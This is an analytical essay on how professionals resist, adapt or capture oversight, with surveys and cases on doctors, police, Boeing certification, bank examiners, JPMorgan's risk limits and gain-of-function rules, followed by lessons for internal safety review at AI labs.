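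Overseers can also lose authority through everyday contact. In *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (2014), Huising traced how scientists' criticism gradually weakened safety experts' control over their own work. An angry reply from a professor gives a safety officer a reason to ask for less next time. After enough such replies, the scientists in effect decide what the officer may ask for, even though the safety office still exists. Unlike the opponents at Calhoun, who punished colleagues for following a rule, these scientists put pressure on the people who enforced the rules.

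Yet some departures from a rule are sensible. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Huising and Susan Silbey studied how a university put a new safety system into practice. They argue that no general rule fits every laboratory exactly, so the most effective staff keep daily practice within an acceptable range of the rule. These staff ask how people actually do the work, gather accounts from everyone involved, and negotiate adjustments.

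Suppose a rule requires a full hazard label on every container, and a laboratory fills 300 tiny tubes a day. A safety officer might accept a numbered code on each tube and a full label on the rack. The scientists avoid hours of pointless work, and anyone who picks up a tube can still find out what is in it.

Scientists and other professionals can also adapt rules for themselves. In *Co-opting Regulation* (2022), Joelle Evans and Silbey describe professionals who keep control of their work under regulation by using their discretion to combine legal requirements with their own expertise. If this is common, a rule may reduce professional autonomy less than people first fear, and some may come to value a rule they can use for their own purposes.

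An adjustment can also defeat a rule's purpose, as the "exempt days" did when they ruined the monitoring of nurses in Udaipur. Observers may disagree about whether an adjustment is a practical compromise or decoupling. These studies followed authority and daily practice rather than accidents, so they cannot show which adjustments kept people safe. Huising or Silbey also worked on all four, so the studies are less independent than if four separate teams had done them. A direct check would be to give a coded tube to a chemist who is new to the laboratory and see whether she can find out what is in it.

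An evaluator embedded in an AI lab has a choice similar to that of Huising's two groups. If she helps run the routine tests, she will probably learn more about a model and meet more of the people who built it than if she reads only the finished report. She will also depend more on their goodwill, which makes their criticism harder to ignore.

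## Surveys of professionals whose decisions are reviewed by outsiders

Kellogg and Huising studied only a few workplaces, so their findings may not be typical. With a survey, researchers can ask hundreds or thousands of people what they stand to lose from a control, how fairly the overseer treats them, and how they have responded to the control. Very few surveys have covered all three questions, and the answers depend on what people are willing to admit.

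Hee-Woong Kim and Atreyi Kankanhalli came closest to directly measuring what employees stood to lose from a change. For *Investigating User Resistance to Information Systems Implementation* (2009), they surveyed 202 employees whose company was about to introduce a new enterprise system, software that runs many of a firm's routine processes. They asked employees how much time and trouble they expected from the switch, and whether they would oppose it or refuse to cooperate. Employees who expected more time and trouble resisted more. Those who felt able to cope with the change, or whose colleagues approved of it, resisted less, largely because they expected it to take less time and trouble.

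This survey measured the losses employees expected before the system arrived, as Markus had recommended. But it mainly measured effort and inconvenience rather than lost authority, and no outsider was about to review these employees' decisions. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did once the system was running.

Kim and Kankanhalli attributed the resistance partly to status quo bias, a stronger preference for the present arrangement than its merits justify. Lee and Joshi, in *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research*, reviewed later studies and found that most had tested only whether people weigh drawbacks against benefits, which is not a bias. For example, an employee might oppose a system because it will give her three weeks of extra work.

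### Doctors and insurers' reviewers

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment unless its reviewers agree that the patient needs it. The doctor can still prescribe it, but a patient who can't afford it will go without, so the reviewer often decides whether the patient gets the treatment.

In 1998, Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association's ethics institute and his team mailed a survey to a random sample of 1,124 practising US doctors, and 720 (64%) replied (Halyard, 2000, *Study finds that US doctors must deceive insurers to provide quality health*). *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000) found that 39% had misreported something to an insurer at least "sometimes" in the past year to get a patient's care covered.

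According to the press report *Doctors Say They Deceive Insurers to Help Patients*, patients had asked 37% of the doctors to deceive an insurer sometimes or more often, and 28.5% of the doctors thought good care required them to "game" the system. Of those who had misreported, 54% said they did it more often than in the past.

A response rate of 64% is good for a mailed survey, but the doctors who didn't reply could still change the result a lot. About 281 doctors admitted misreporting. If none of the 404 who didn't reply had misreported, the share among all the doctors contacted would be 25%, and if all of them had, it would be 61%. A separate magazine survey, described in Medical Economics' *Managed care*, found lower figures, from 10% of paediatricians to 32% of internists (specialists in adult medicine).

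The survey did not measure doctors' rank or how much authority each had lost. A later analysis of the same answers, *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, linked misreporting to doctors' ethical beliefs, requests from patients, lack of time, and the share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The trouble of dealing with reviewers contributed only indirectly. According to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, Wynia and colleagues suggested that doctors might see misreporting as a way of standing up for the patient, or even as a duty.

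Wynia later told American Medical News (2005) that the public was "unperturbed" by his findings. That reaction does not show that the doctors were right about which treatments were necessary, because patients want their own treatment covered while everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. The survey did not measure whether the doctors were right either.

The American Medical Association (AMA) now surveys doctors every year about prior authorisation, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before it will pay. The latest *AMA survey* covered 1,000 practising doctors in December 2025. Of these, 95% said prior authorisation delayed necessary care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a patient's hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. On average, a doctor completed 40 requests a week, which took the doctor and staff 13 hours.

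The American Medical Association (AMA) is a party to this dispute, because it represents doctors and campaigns to change the rules. Its survey method also favours critical answers. The *2024 AMA prior authorization physician survey* used an online panel, accepted only doctors who made prior authorization requests in a typical week, and reported no response rate. One question was about how often the process delayed "access to necessary care", although the reviewer has to decide whether the care is necessary. Insurers also say they are making progress on their 2025 pledge to simplify the process, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*.

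Many doctors questioned the competence of the people reviewing them. When a doctor argues a case by telephone, the insurer is supposed to provide another clinician as a "peer". Only 16% of the doctors who had taken part in these calls said the peer often or always had suitable qualifications. This fits Freidson's view that professionals accept judgement from colleagues more readily than from outsiders. The complaint may also be fair, for example if an eye surgeon is reviewing a cancer treatment. Doctors were not asked in the survey whether they would accept a refusal from someone they considered qualified.

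Some independent evidence supports part of the complaint. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of requests for care that private insurers had refused under Medicare, the public programme for older people. She found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, which means insurers had denied some patients care they were entitled to, although most of the refusals were within the rules.

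### Scientists who feel unfairly treated

In 2002, Brian Martinson and his colleagues mailed a survey to 7,760 biomedical and social scientists who had funding from the US National Institutes of Health. They received 3,247 usable replies, about 42%. *Normative dissonance in science*, another paper from the survey, gives the same total. Mid-career researchers replied at a higher rate (49%) than those starting out (36%).

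Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists’ Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, used a survey of scientists to study two kinds of perceived unfairness. It can be distributive, as when a scientist thinks her rewards are too small for her effort, or procedural, as when she thinks the process for making decisions about her is unfair. Scientists who perceived more unfairness of either kind also reported more misbehaviour of their own.

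Much of this misbehaviour had nothing to do with resisting oversight. In an earlier paper on the survey, published in *Nature* in 2005, the team reported that a third of the scientists admitted at least one of ten serious kinds of misconduct in the previous three years. These included using other people's ideas without credit and changing a study under pressure from a funder. The items closest to resistance were about breaking the rules that ethics boards enforce for research on people. Only 0.3% said they had ignored major requirements, and 7.6% had got round minor ones. The survey recorded career stage, but not what a scientist would lose if an ethics board took over one of her decisions.

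Martinson and colleagues (2010), in *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity*, extended the question to outside overseers. In 2006 and 2007 they mailed a survey to 5,000 randomly chosen academics at 50 leading American universities, asking how fairly they felt their department, university and regulators treated them. Those who felt fairly treated again reported less misbehaviour. Because the study combined regulators with employers, it is hard to tell whether a fair regulator can make up for an unfair employer.

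### Police officers and civilian monitors

American police departments usually investigate complaints against their own officers. *Police Skepticism of Citizen Oversight* (Wells and Schafer, 2007) reports that by 2007 more than 100 civilian bodies also had some role in overseeing the police. Police unions had long argued that such bodies would damage morale and make officers trust the complaints process less.

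De Angelis and Kupchik (2007), in *Citizen Oversight, Procedural Justice, and Officer Perceptions of the Complaint Investigation Process*, analysed anonymous mailed surveys that asked 373 police officers in one large city department in the western United States how satisfied they were with the way the city handled complaints. Officers who considered the process fair and the authorities legitimate were more satisfied, and these views mattered more than the outcomes of their own cases. Officers who trusted the department's commanders and internal investigators were also more satisfied, but trust in civilian oversight made no significant difference.

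Officers' trust in the people running the process mattered only when those people were insiders. This may be because civilian monitors often only review an investigation and make recommendations, while the chief decides on the punishment. An officer then has little reason to care whether the monitor is fair. If the monitor could dismiss the officer, the monitor's fairness might matter as much as the chief's.

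Rank affected satisfaction only indirectly, through other attitudes. *Ethnicity, trust, and acceptance of authority among police officers* (De Angelis and Kupchik, 2009) used 648 replies from one department and found that rank was among the stronger predictors of whether officers would comply with decisions they disagreed with. Morale and perceived fairness were also strong predictors. So rank seems to matter, but it is a poor measure of how much an officer has at stake. A captain has more authority over discipline than a patrol officer, but the patrol officer is more likely to face a complaint from someone she has arrested.

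The 2009 paper very likely used a survey of Denver's police that De Angelis oversaw for the city's Independent Monitor, since that survey also drew 648 replies, or 43% of the force. Kilzer (2006), in *Denver cops believe they lack city backing*, reported that only 5% of those officers thought the mayor's administration supported the police, and 14.7% thought their own commanders did. Their distrust therefore extended to leaders inside the department as well as outsiders.

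A year later, the share of officers who were satisfied with the complaints process or neutral about it had risen from 36% to 70%, according to Ensslin (2007), in *Denver complaint process gets officers’ nod*. The response rate had fallen to 29%, so the unhappiest officers may have stopped replying. That cannot explain the whole rise, because the number of satisfied or neutral replies also grew, from about 233 to 307. But the surveys were anonymous, so nobody could tell whether individual officers had changed their minds or different officers had replied. The monitor also commissioned both surveys and had an interest in a good result.

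The Denver figures suggest that officers can become more satisfied with a complaints process while a civilian monitor oversees it. But Wells and Schafer found that officers in one Illinois city supported civilian oversight less when it was more independent. They were united against giving civilians power over complaints or the power to summon witnesses, though they were less opposed to some functions that could change police policy. We would expect this pattern if officers were resisting a loss of power, because the department cannot control an independent investigator's conclusions. Officers may also have doubted that civilians could investigate well, which would matter more if the investigators had real power.

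### Whether stake or fairness matters more

None of these surveys properly compared the two explanations. A proper comparison would measure both what each person could lose and how fair they thought the overseer was, then relate both to their opposition.

| Survey | Stake or rank | Fairness | What went with resistance, misconduct or dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kankanhalli | Expected cost of switching | Not measured | Higher expected cost |
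| Wynia and colleagues | No measure of lost authority or rank | No direct measure | Beliefs about gaming the system, patients' requests, lack of time |
| AMA | Time spent, but no comparison of doctors with more and less to lose | Whether reviewers were qualified | Not tested |
| Martinson and colleagues, 2006 | Career stage only | Fairness of rewards and procedures | More perceived unfairness |
| De Angelis and Kupchik, 2007 | Rank | Fairness of the complaints process | More perceived unfairness; rank only indirectly |

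Surveys support both fairness and expected loss as explanations for resistance, though only one measured expected loss. The evidence for fairness covers more people, but most of it concerns satisfaction or general misconduct. An officer can be satisfied with how the city handles complaints and still vote against giving a civilian board more power.

The police officers also never had the right to decide complaints against themselves, just as the drivers in Tyler's research could not set their own fines. The chief had that right and would lose part of it to a civilian board with a veto. A research lead who used to approve her own releases is in the chief's position, but the chief's opinion is hard to learn from an anonymous survey because a department has only one chief. The doctors are a better comparison because reviewers took over part of a decision that doctors had once made. But neither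 survey of doctors compared those who had lost a lot of discretion with those who had lost little.

### What people do not admit

People may underreport rule-breaking even in anonymous surveys because they fear exposure, want to look good, or do not regard what they did as misconduct. In a 2012 study, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices, and told some of them that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and even the higher figure leaves out anyone who falsified data but did not admit it.

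Quiet resistance is especially hard to count. A doctor who stops requesting a treatment because the insurer always refuses it has not misreported anything. Doctors may also disagree with a refusal without appealing it. In the AMA's 2024 survey, only a fifth of doctors said they always appealed, and the most common reason for not appealing was that they expected to lose, based on past experience. A team that deliberately classifies a major release as a minor one may sincerely describe this as ordinary judgement.

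Researchers can protect survey respondents by making some answers random. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No one can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but researchers can still estimate how common the conduct is. If 65 out of 100 people say "yes", about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 15 or so came from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%. The method needs large samples and people who follow the instructions, and it can't account for people who don't respond.

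### Which came first

The link between perceived unfairness and misconduct could run in either direction. A scientist may break rules because she feels mistreated, or she may decide the system is unfair to excuse what she has already done. Overwork could also cause both the misconduct and the sense of unfairness. Similarly, an employee who dislikes a new system for some other reason may exaggerate how long it will take to learn. Since one questionnaire collects both answers, a person in a bad mood may answer every question more negatively.

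In an experiment, Rachel Werner and colleagues (2002) gave doctors an imaginary patient whose insurer had refused to pay, and randomly varied details such as how long an appeal would take. Doctors were more willing to misreport when the appeal was more trouble. A burdensome review can therefore make doctors more willing to evade it, though they may act differently with real patients.

What people say they stand to lose from a change also depends partly on how it is described to them. *Trapped in the Status Quo* reports an experiment on replacing a familiar computer system. People were less willing to switch when the researchers framed the choice as a gain, and more willing when they framed it as a loss. This is probably because people play safe when they expect to gain but take risks to avoid a loss, and the familiar system feels safe.

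Jerald Greenberg (1990) measured theft from factories during a temporary 15% pay cut instead of relying on self-reports. Managers at one plant explained the cut fully and with regret, while managers at another said very little. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second. Workers at both lost the same share of their pay, so the size of the loss cannot explain the difference, though the plants may have differed in other ways. These results suggest that people responded both to what they lost and to how managers treated them.

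## Cases from aircraft certification, banking and pathogen research

A congressional committee can demand emails that show what people might not admit in an anonymous survey. After two Boeing aircraft crashed and JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on a single bet, investigators reconstructed how each company had treated the people whose job was to check it. The long dispute over dangerous pathogens is recorded in public arguments between virologists and their overseers.

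### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before any airline can fly it in the United States. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. Under a programme that began in 2005, Boeing has a unit of engineers and inspectors who legally represent the FAA, although Boeing employs them.

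The FAA delegates some of its checking to Boeing because Boeing knows far more about its aircraft than the government does. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that favours delegation, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. If the FAA did all the checking itself, it would have to hire many of Boeing's engineers or keep airlines waiting for years.

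The representatives were therefore overseeing their own managers, who had a lot to lose. In the 2010s, Boeing was hurrying to sell its 737 MAX in competition with a new Airbus. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, so any apparent difference between the MAX and older 737s could be expensive.

One difference was MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Bad sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

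The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation, concludes that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. In several cases they raised a safety problem inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to. The FAA also did not learn at the time that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic.

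Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". This is some of the best evidence in the report because the engineers answered two years before the first 737 MAX crash, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. But the figure does not show how often the pressure changed a decision, and a manager may sincerely think she was only setting a deadline.

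Pressure also affected the regulator. The committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey for the FAA in early 2020, 56% of staff in its certification service thought the agency was under too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety.

The FAA's penalties were small compared with what was at stake for Boeing. By 2015 the agency had 13 open enforcement investigations into the company, which it settled for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if Boeing failed to improve. The full $36 million would have covered the Southwest discount on only 36 aircraft. The settlement also barred the two heads of Boeing's unit from advocating for the company, because the FAA had found representatives doing so.

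Employees with no role in certification fared no better. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned his superiors that tired workers and a rushed schedule were endangering quality. The *Seattle Times* reported that some teams had asked about stopping the line to catch up, and that managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to every director. The board never replied, and the second MAX crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the directors. The FAA took five months to interview him and did so only after members of Congress complained.

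Pierson knew nothing about MCAS, so his warnings probably would not have prevented the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and examined only Boeing's unit, so they cannot show that delegation fails at other manufacturers. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If it did, the rules allowed representatives to leave the FAA uninformed, and a duty to report problems might have helped more than extra inspections.

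Congress also ordered a panel of outside experts to review the programme and Boeing's safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found that employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the panel thought Boeing had improved its unit by reorganising it, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through a representative's salary or place in the order of layoffs. Unlike the Gujarat auditors paid from a central fund, Boeing's representatives are still paid by the company they check.

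The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). One panel member testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents. The panel's findings therefore describe the conditions in which inspectors worked but do not show that fear of retaliation caused any particular defect.

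After the crashes, the FAA took back only part of what it had delegated. It began issuing every airworthiness certificate itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing in August 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. The attempt stalled after a door-sized panel blew out of a MAX in mid-air in January 2024.

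From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Eight months of data showed similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and on July 20, 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of them for both models (FAA, 2026). *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls winning back regulators' trust crucial to Boeing's efforts to build more aircraft and improve its finances.

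Alternating the weeks was a good test because the same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the results and might return its authority if the results matched, so it had an unusually strong reason to be careful. The test also did not cover design approval. MCAS was part of an approved design, so an inspector who checked that each aircraft matched the design would have passed it.

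### Examiners who work inside banks

A bank's managers decide which loans and trades to make, within legal limits. Regulators station examiners in the offices of the largest American banks, where they read internal reports and question managers. If an examiner finds a problem and her agency orders the bank to fix it, the bank may have to give up a profitable business, and its executives may lose part of their bonuses.

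After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim to review what it had done wrong. He reported in 2009 that a number of people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and had looked less hard for problems as a result, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). One supervisor told Beim he had seen the "capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove this remark, but he refused.

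Examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to another passage quoted by Bloomberg News. This helps explain their deference. Their belief was reasonable, since a banker can answer a hostile examiner's questions slowly and literally. But an examiner who never risks the relationship cannot use what she learns from it. Bankers may have won deference just by being pleasant, whereas the safety experts Huising studied gave way to professors who were angry.

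A second account came from Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance, and she said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in which Fed staff sounded reluctant to press Goldman on a deal that troubled them.

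The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about a bank. It can also reasonably argue that a new examiner's conclusion should not become the Fed's official view until her colleagues have checked it. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, so the court never decided whose account was right. Segarra chose which meetings to record, and journalists chose which parts to publish. But the recordings are more convincing alongside Beim's report, because the Fed had commissioned it and he had reached similar conclusions two years before she arrived.

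### A limit that moved

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2011 and early 2012, its London traders built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's risk managers were responsible for keeping the position within set limits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, had examiners inside the bank. To obey the limits, the traders would have had to cut the position and accept losses that might have disappeared if they waited.

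The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in 2013. Its investigators found that the bank's London office had broken risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. By April 17, the office had exceeded one limit by 1,074% and had been over it for 71 days, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

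The office pushed for a new risk model instead of changing the trades, according to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. The model estimated "value at risk", the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in every hundred. In January 2012 the new model cut the estimate for the office by about half.

Suppose a trading desk has a value-at-risk limit of $100 million, and the old model estimates its value at risk at $130 million. The desk would have to sell some holdings to comply. If a new model estimates $65 million for the same holdings, the desk complies without selling anything and can even take on more risk, although the possible losses on those holdings haven't changed.

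The office's managers argued that the old model exaggerated the risk. They could have been right, since risk models are often poor and an old limit may not suit a new portfolio. The bank's own inquiry later found that staff ran the new model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that a formula error made the risk look smaller. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012.

Another internal gauge had projected in February that the position could lose $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The forecast was so close partly by luck, but a warning of a loss that large should have been re-examined.

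The office also changed how it valued its trades. The Hill reports that a bank spreadsheet from March showed the year's losses as $161 million under the new method and $593 million under the old one.

The OCC, the bank's outside overseer, did little better. The Senate investigators found that the bank had withheld important information from the OCC, sometimes at the request of the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon (Treasury & Risk, 2013). But the bank had also sent the OCC reports that showed hundreds of breaches. OCC officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The investigators criticised both the OCC and the bank (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The bank's executives denied intending to mislead anyone. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay American and British regulators about $920 million.

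The limits had owners, the breaches were reported to the right people, and a named manager could have ordered the traders to sell, so this case does not fit well with Frimpong's fear that oversight fails because nobody knows who is in charge. The people who were over the limit asked for a different measure, and the bank granted it while they were still over. To guard against this without keeping a bad model forever, a bank could run the old and new models side by side for several months and require a desk to get back under the old limit before the new one takes effect.

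An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its safety tests. When a model fails, the developers may find a real fault in the test, but they will search much harder for one than if the model had passed.

### Virologists and the experiments they wanted to run

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. By then, H5N1 had infected only several hundred people, but more than half had died. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities.

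At the time, scientists largely decided which experiments to propose, funders decided which to pay for, and journals decided what to publish. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the two papers only after the teams had finished the work. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no veto, but the journals delayed publication in response.

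The two teams risked losing publications, grants and perhaps their line of research. They objected openly, mainly on public health grounds. They said that countries monitoring bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus were dangerous, and that vaccine makers needed time to prepare. Many scientists already knew the results, so withholding the details might only keep them from people who could use them well. In January 2012 the researchers and their colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, though six of its 18 voting members opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers appeared within months.

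Critics replied that health officials could get much of the same information from safer experiments, and that a new vaccine would still have to match whatever virus caused a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work for a year had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, using different assumptions about his own laboratory's precautions, replied that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

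Fouchier knew his laboratory far better than his critics did, but he also had the most to lose from their estimate. His own estimate was so low that it left almost no room for error in its assumptions, such as the assumption that workers would report any infection. The critics based theirs on accident rates from laboratories whose precautions may have been worse than his. An independent reviewer would have good reason to reject both estimates as they stood and ask each side to justify its inputs.

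In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered some projects that few people considered dangerous, including efforts to develop mice for studying MERS, and the government exempted several of them within about two months. These exemptions are the clearest evidence that the virologists' complaint about vague scope was sound. A federal review process replaced the pause in 2017 but examined only a handful of projects.

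The government announced a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. Research institutions had prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But the day before it was due to start, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with no new policy and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still appeared to be funding risky work.

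The new rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced them eight days later. The rules prohibit federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review work that only might fall into this category and make a recommendation to the funding agency.

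Each lead researcher must still take the first step by stating in writing whether her project is covered. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of the seven outcomes the policy covers is a change in the range of hosts that an agent can infect. A scientist who adapts a human virus to mice to test a vaccine has changed its host range, so whether she needs a review depends on whether experts would see a "non-trivial" likelihood of serious harm. Experts may disagree about whether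 a 1% chance is trivial.

Vague wording deters more research when penalties are heavy. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal grants. Its head is confident that an experiment is safe, but thinks there is a 2% chance that an official will later disagree and ban her from funding for five years. Her expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. If the experiment is worth less than that to her laboratory, she will drop it, and nobody will count it among the policy's effects.

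The vagueness has a purpose, though. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to follow, but it does not cover a dangerous experiment on an organism that nobody thought to include. Wain-Hobson (2026), himself a virologist, welcomes the change for this reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, so the dispute does not simply set scientists against outsiders. The review body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its reasoning on typical cases, since it already has to report on its recommendations every year.

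The scientists' other objection is delay. Under the policy, the review body should finish reviews within 90 days where practicable, and within 30 for urgent projects. By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other essential medical products. But the review body did not exist when the policy appeared. Agencies have until about October 18, 2026, to set it up and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. The suspension of potentially dangerous work under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the review process are in place. Some researchers may therefore wait well over a year before their projects are found to be harmless.

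The scientists' case is weakest on who should decide whether to accept the risk. A virologist knows better than a politician what an experiment is likely to do, but she cannot work out from that knowledge how much danger strangers should bear for its benefits. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said when Trump signed the order that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" His argument supports some form of outside decision but not a vague rule or a slow reviewer, and a scientist can object to those while agreeing that the decision should not be hers alone.

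### What these cases can tell us about AI labs

Two of these inquiries began because something had gone badly wrong, so it is hard to learn from them how often resistance does harm. In an invented example, managers pressure their inspectors at 160 of 200 companies, and 5% of companies have a disaster with or without this pressure. Eight of the ten disasters would be at companies where managers pressured inspectors. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find pressure in 80% of them and might conclude that it caused them, although it made no difference.

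Investigations also leave out quiet successes, such as a Boeing representative persuading her manager to replace a faulty part. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time can look obvious afterwards. Boeing's 2016 survey avoids some of these problems because it came before the crashes, and the alternating weeks of certification do so because the FAA could compare its own weeks with Boeing's.

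Cases are better than surveys at showing how a control fails. Surveys could not have revealed that a trading office, while breaking its limits, would get its risk model changed, or that an engineer could report a danger to her employer but not to the regulator she represented.

Several of these conditions also exist at frontier labs. Few people outside the labs can judge a new model, just as the FAA has too few engineers to redo Boeing's work. Much of the evidence is secret, so an overseer depends on the lab to point out what matters, as the OCC depended on JPMorgan. Rivals' release dates put pressure on a lab's managers, much as Airbus did on Boeing's. An evaluator who works inside a lab could become as deferential as the bank examiners.

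The biggest difference between these fields and AI is legal. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and the OCC can fine a bank or order it to stop a practice, because Congress gave them those powers long ago. In these cases, the agencies failed mostly by not using them. No regulator of comparable age and authority oversees AI labs, so an evaluator who finds a serious fault may be unable to report it to anyone who can stop the release. The US pathogen policy would not transfer easily to AI either, because it works mainly by withholding federal research money, and frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers.

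## Internal safety review in AI companies: interviews, surveys and reported cases

AI companies have no regulator like the FAA, so they mostly review their own products. One team builds a model or feature, and colleagues in safety roles examine it before release. Both groups answer to the same chief executive and face the same launch date. In interviews with researchers, people from both groups have described some hostility to these reviews, but they have talked more about deadlines and career incentives that favor other work.

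### Goodwill without time

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All worked at least partly on "responsible AI", which included checking machine-learning products for bias and finding ways to explain their decisions. Fourteen did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews. At several companies, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release.

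Some of these people met hostility. Many said the work could be a "taboo topic", and one data scientist complained that colleagues "weren't open for scrutinization". But the problem most of them named was that they could not show what their work achieved. Their companies tracked revenue, clicks and new users, and when a reviewer prevents a scandal, there is no event to cite as evidence.

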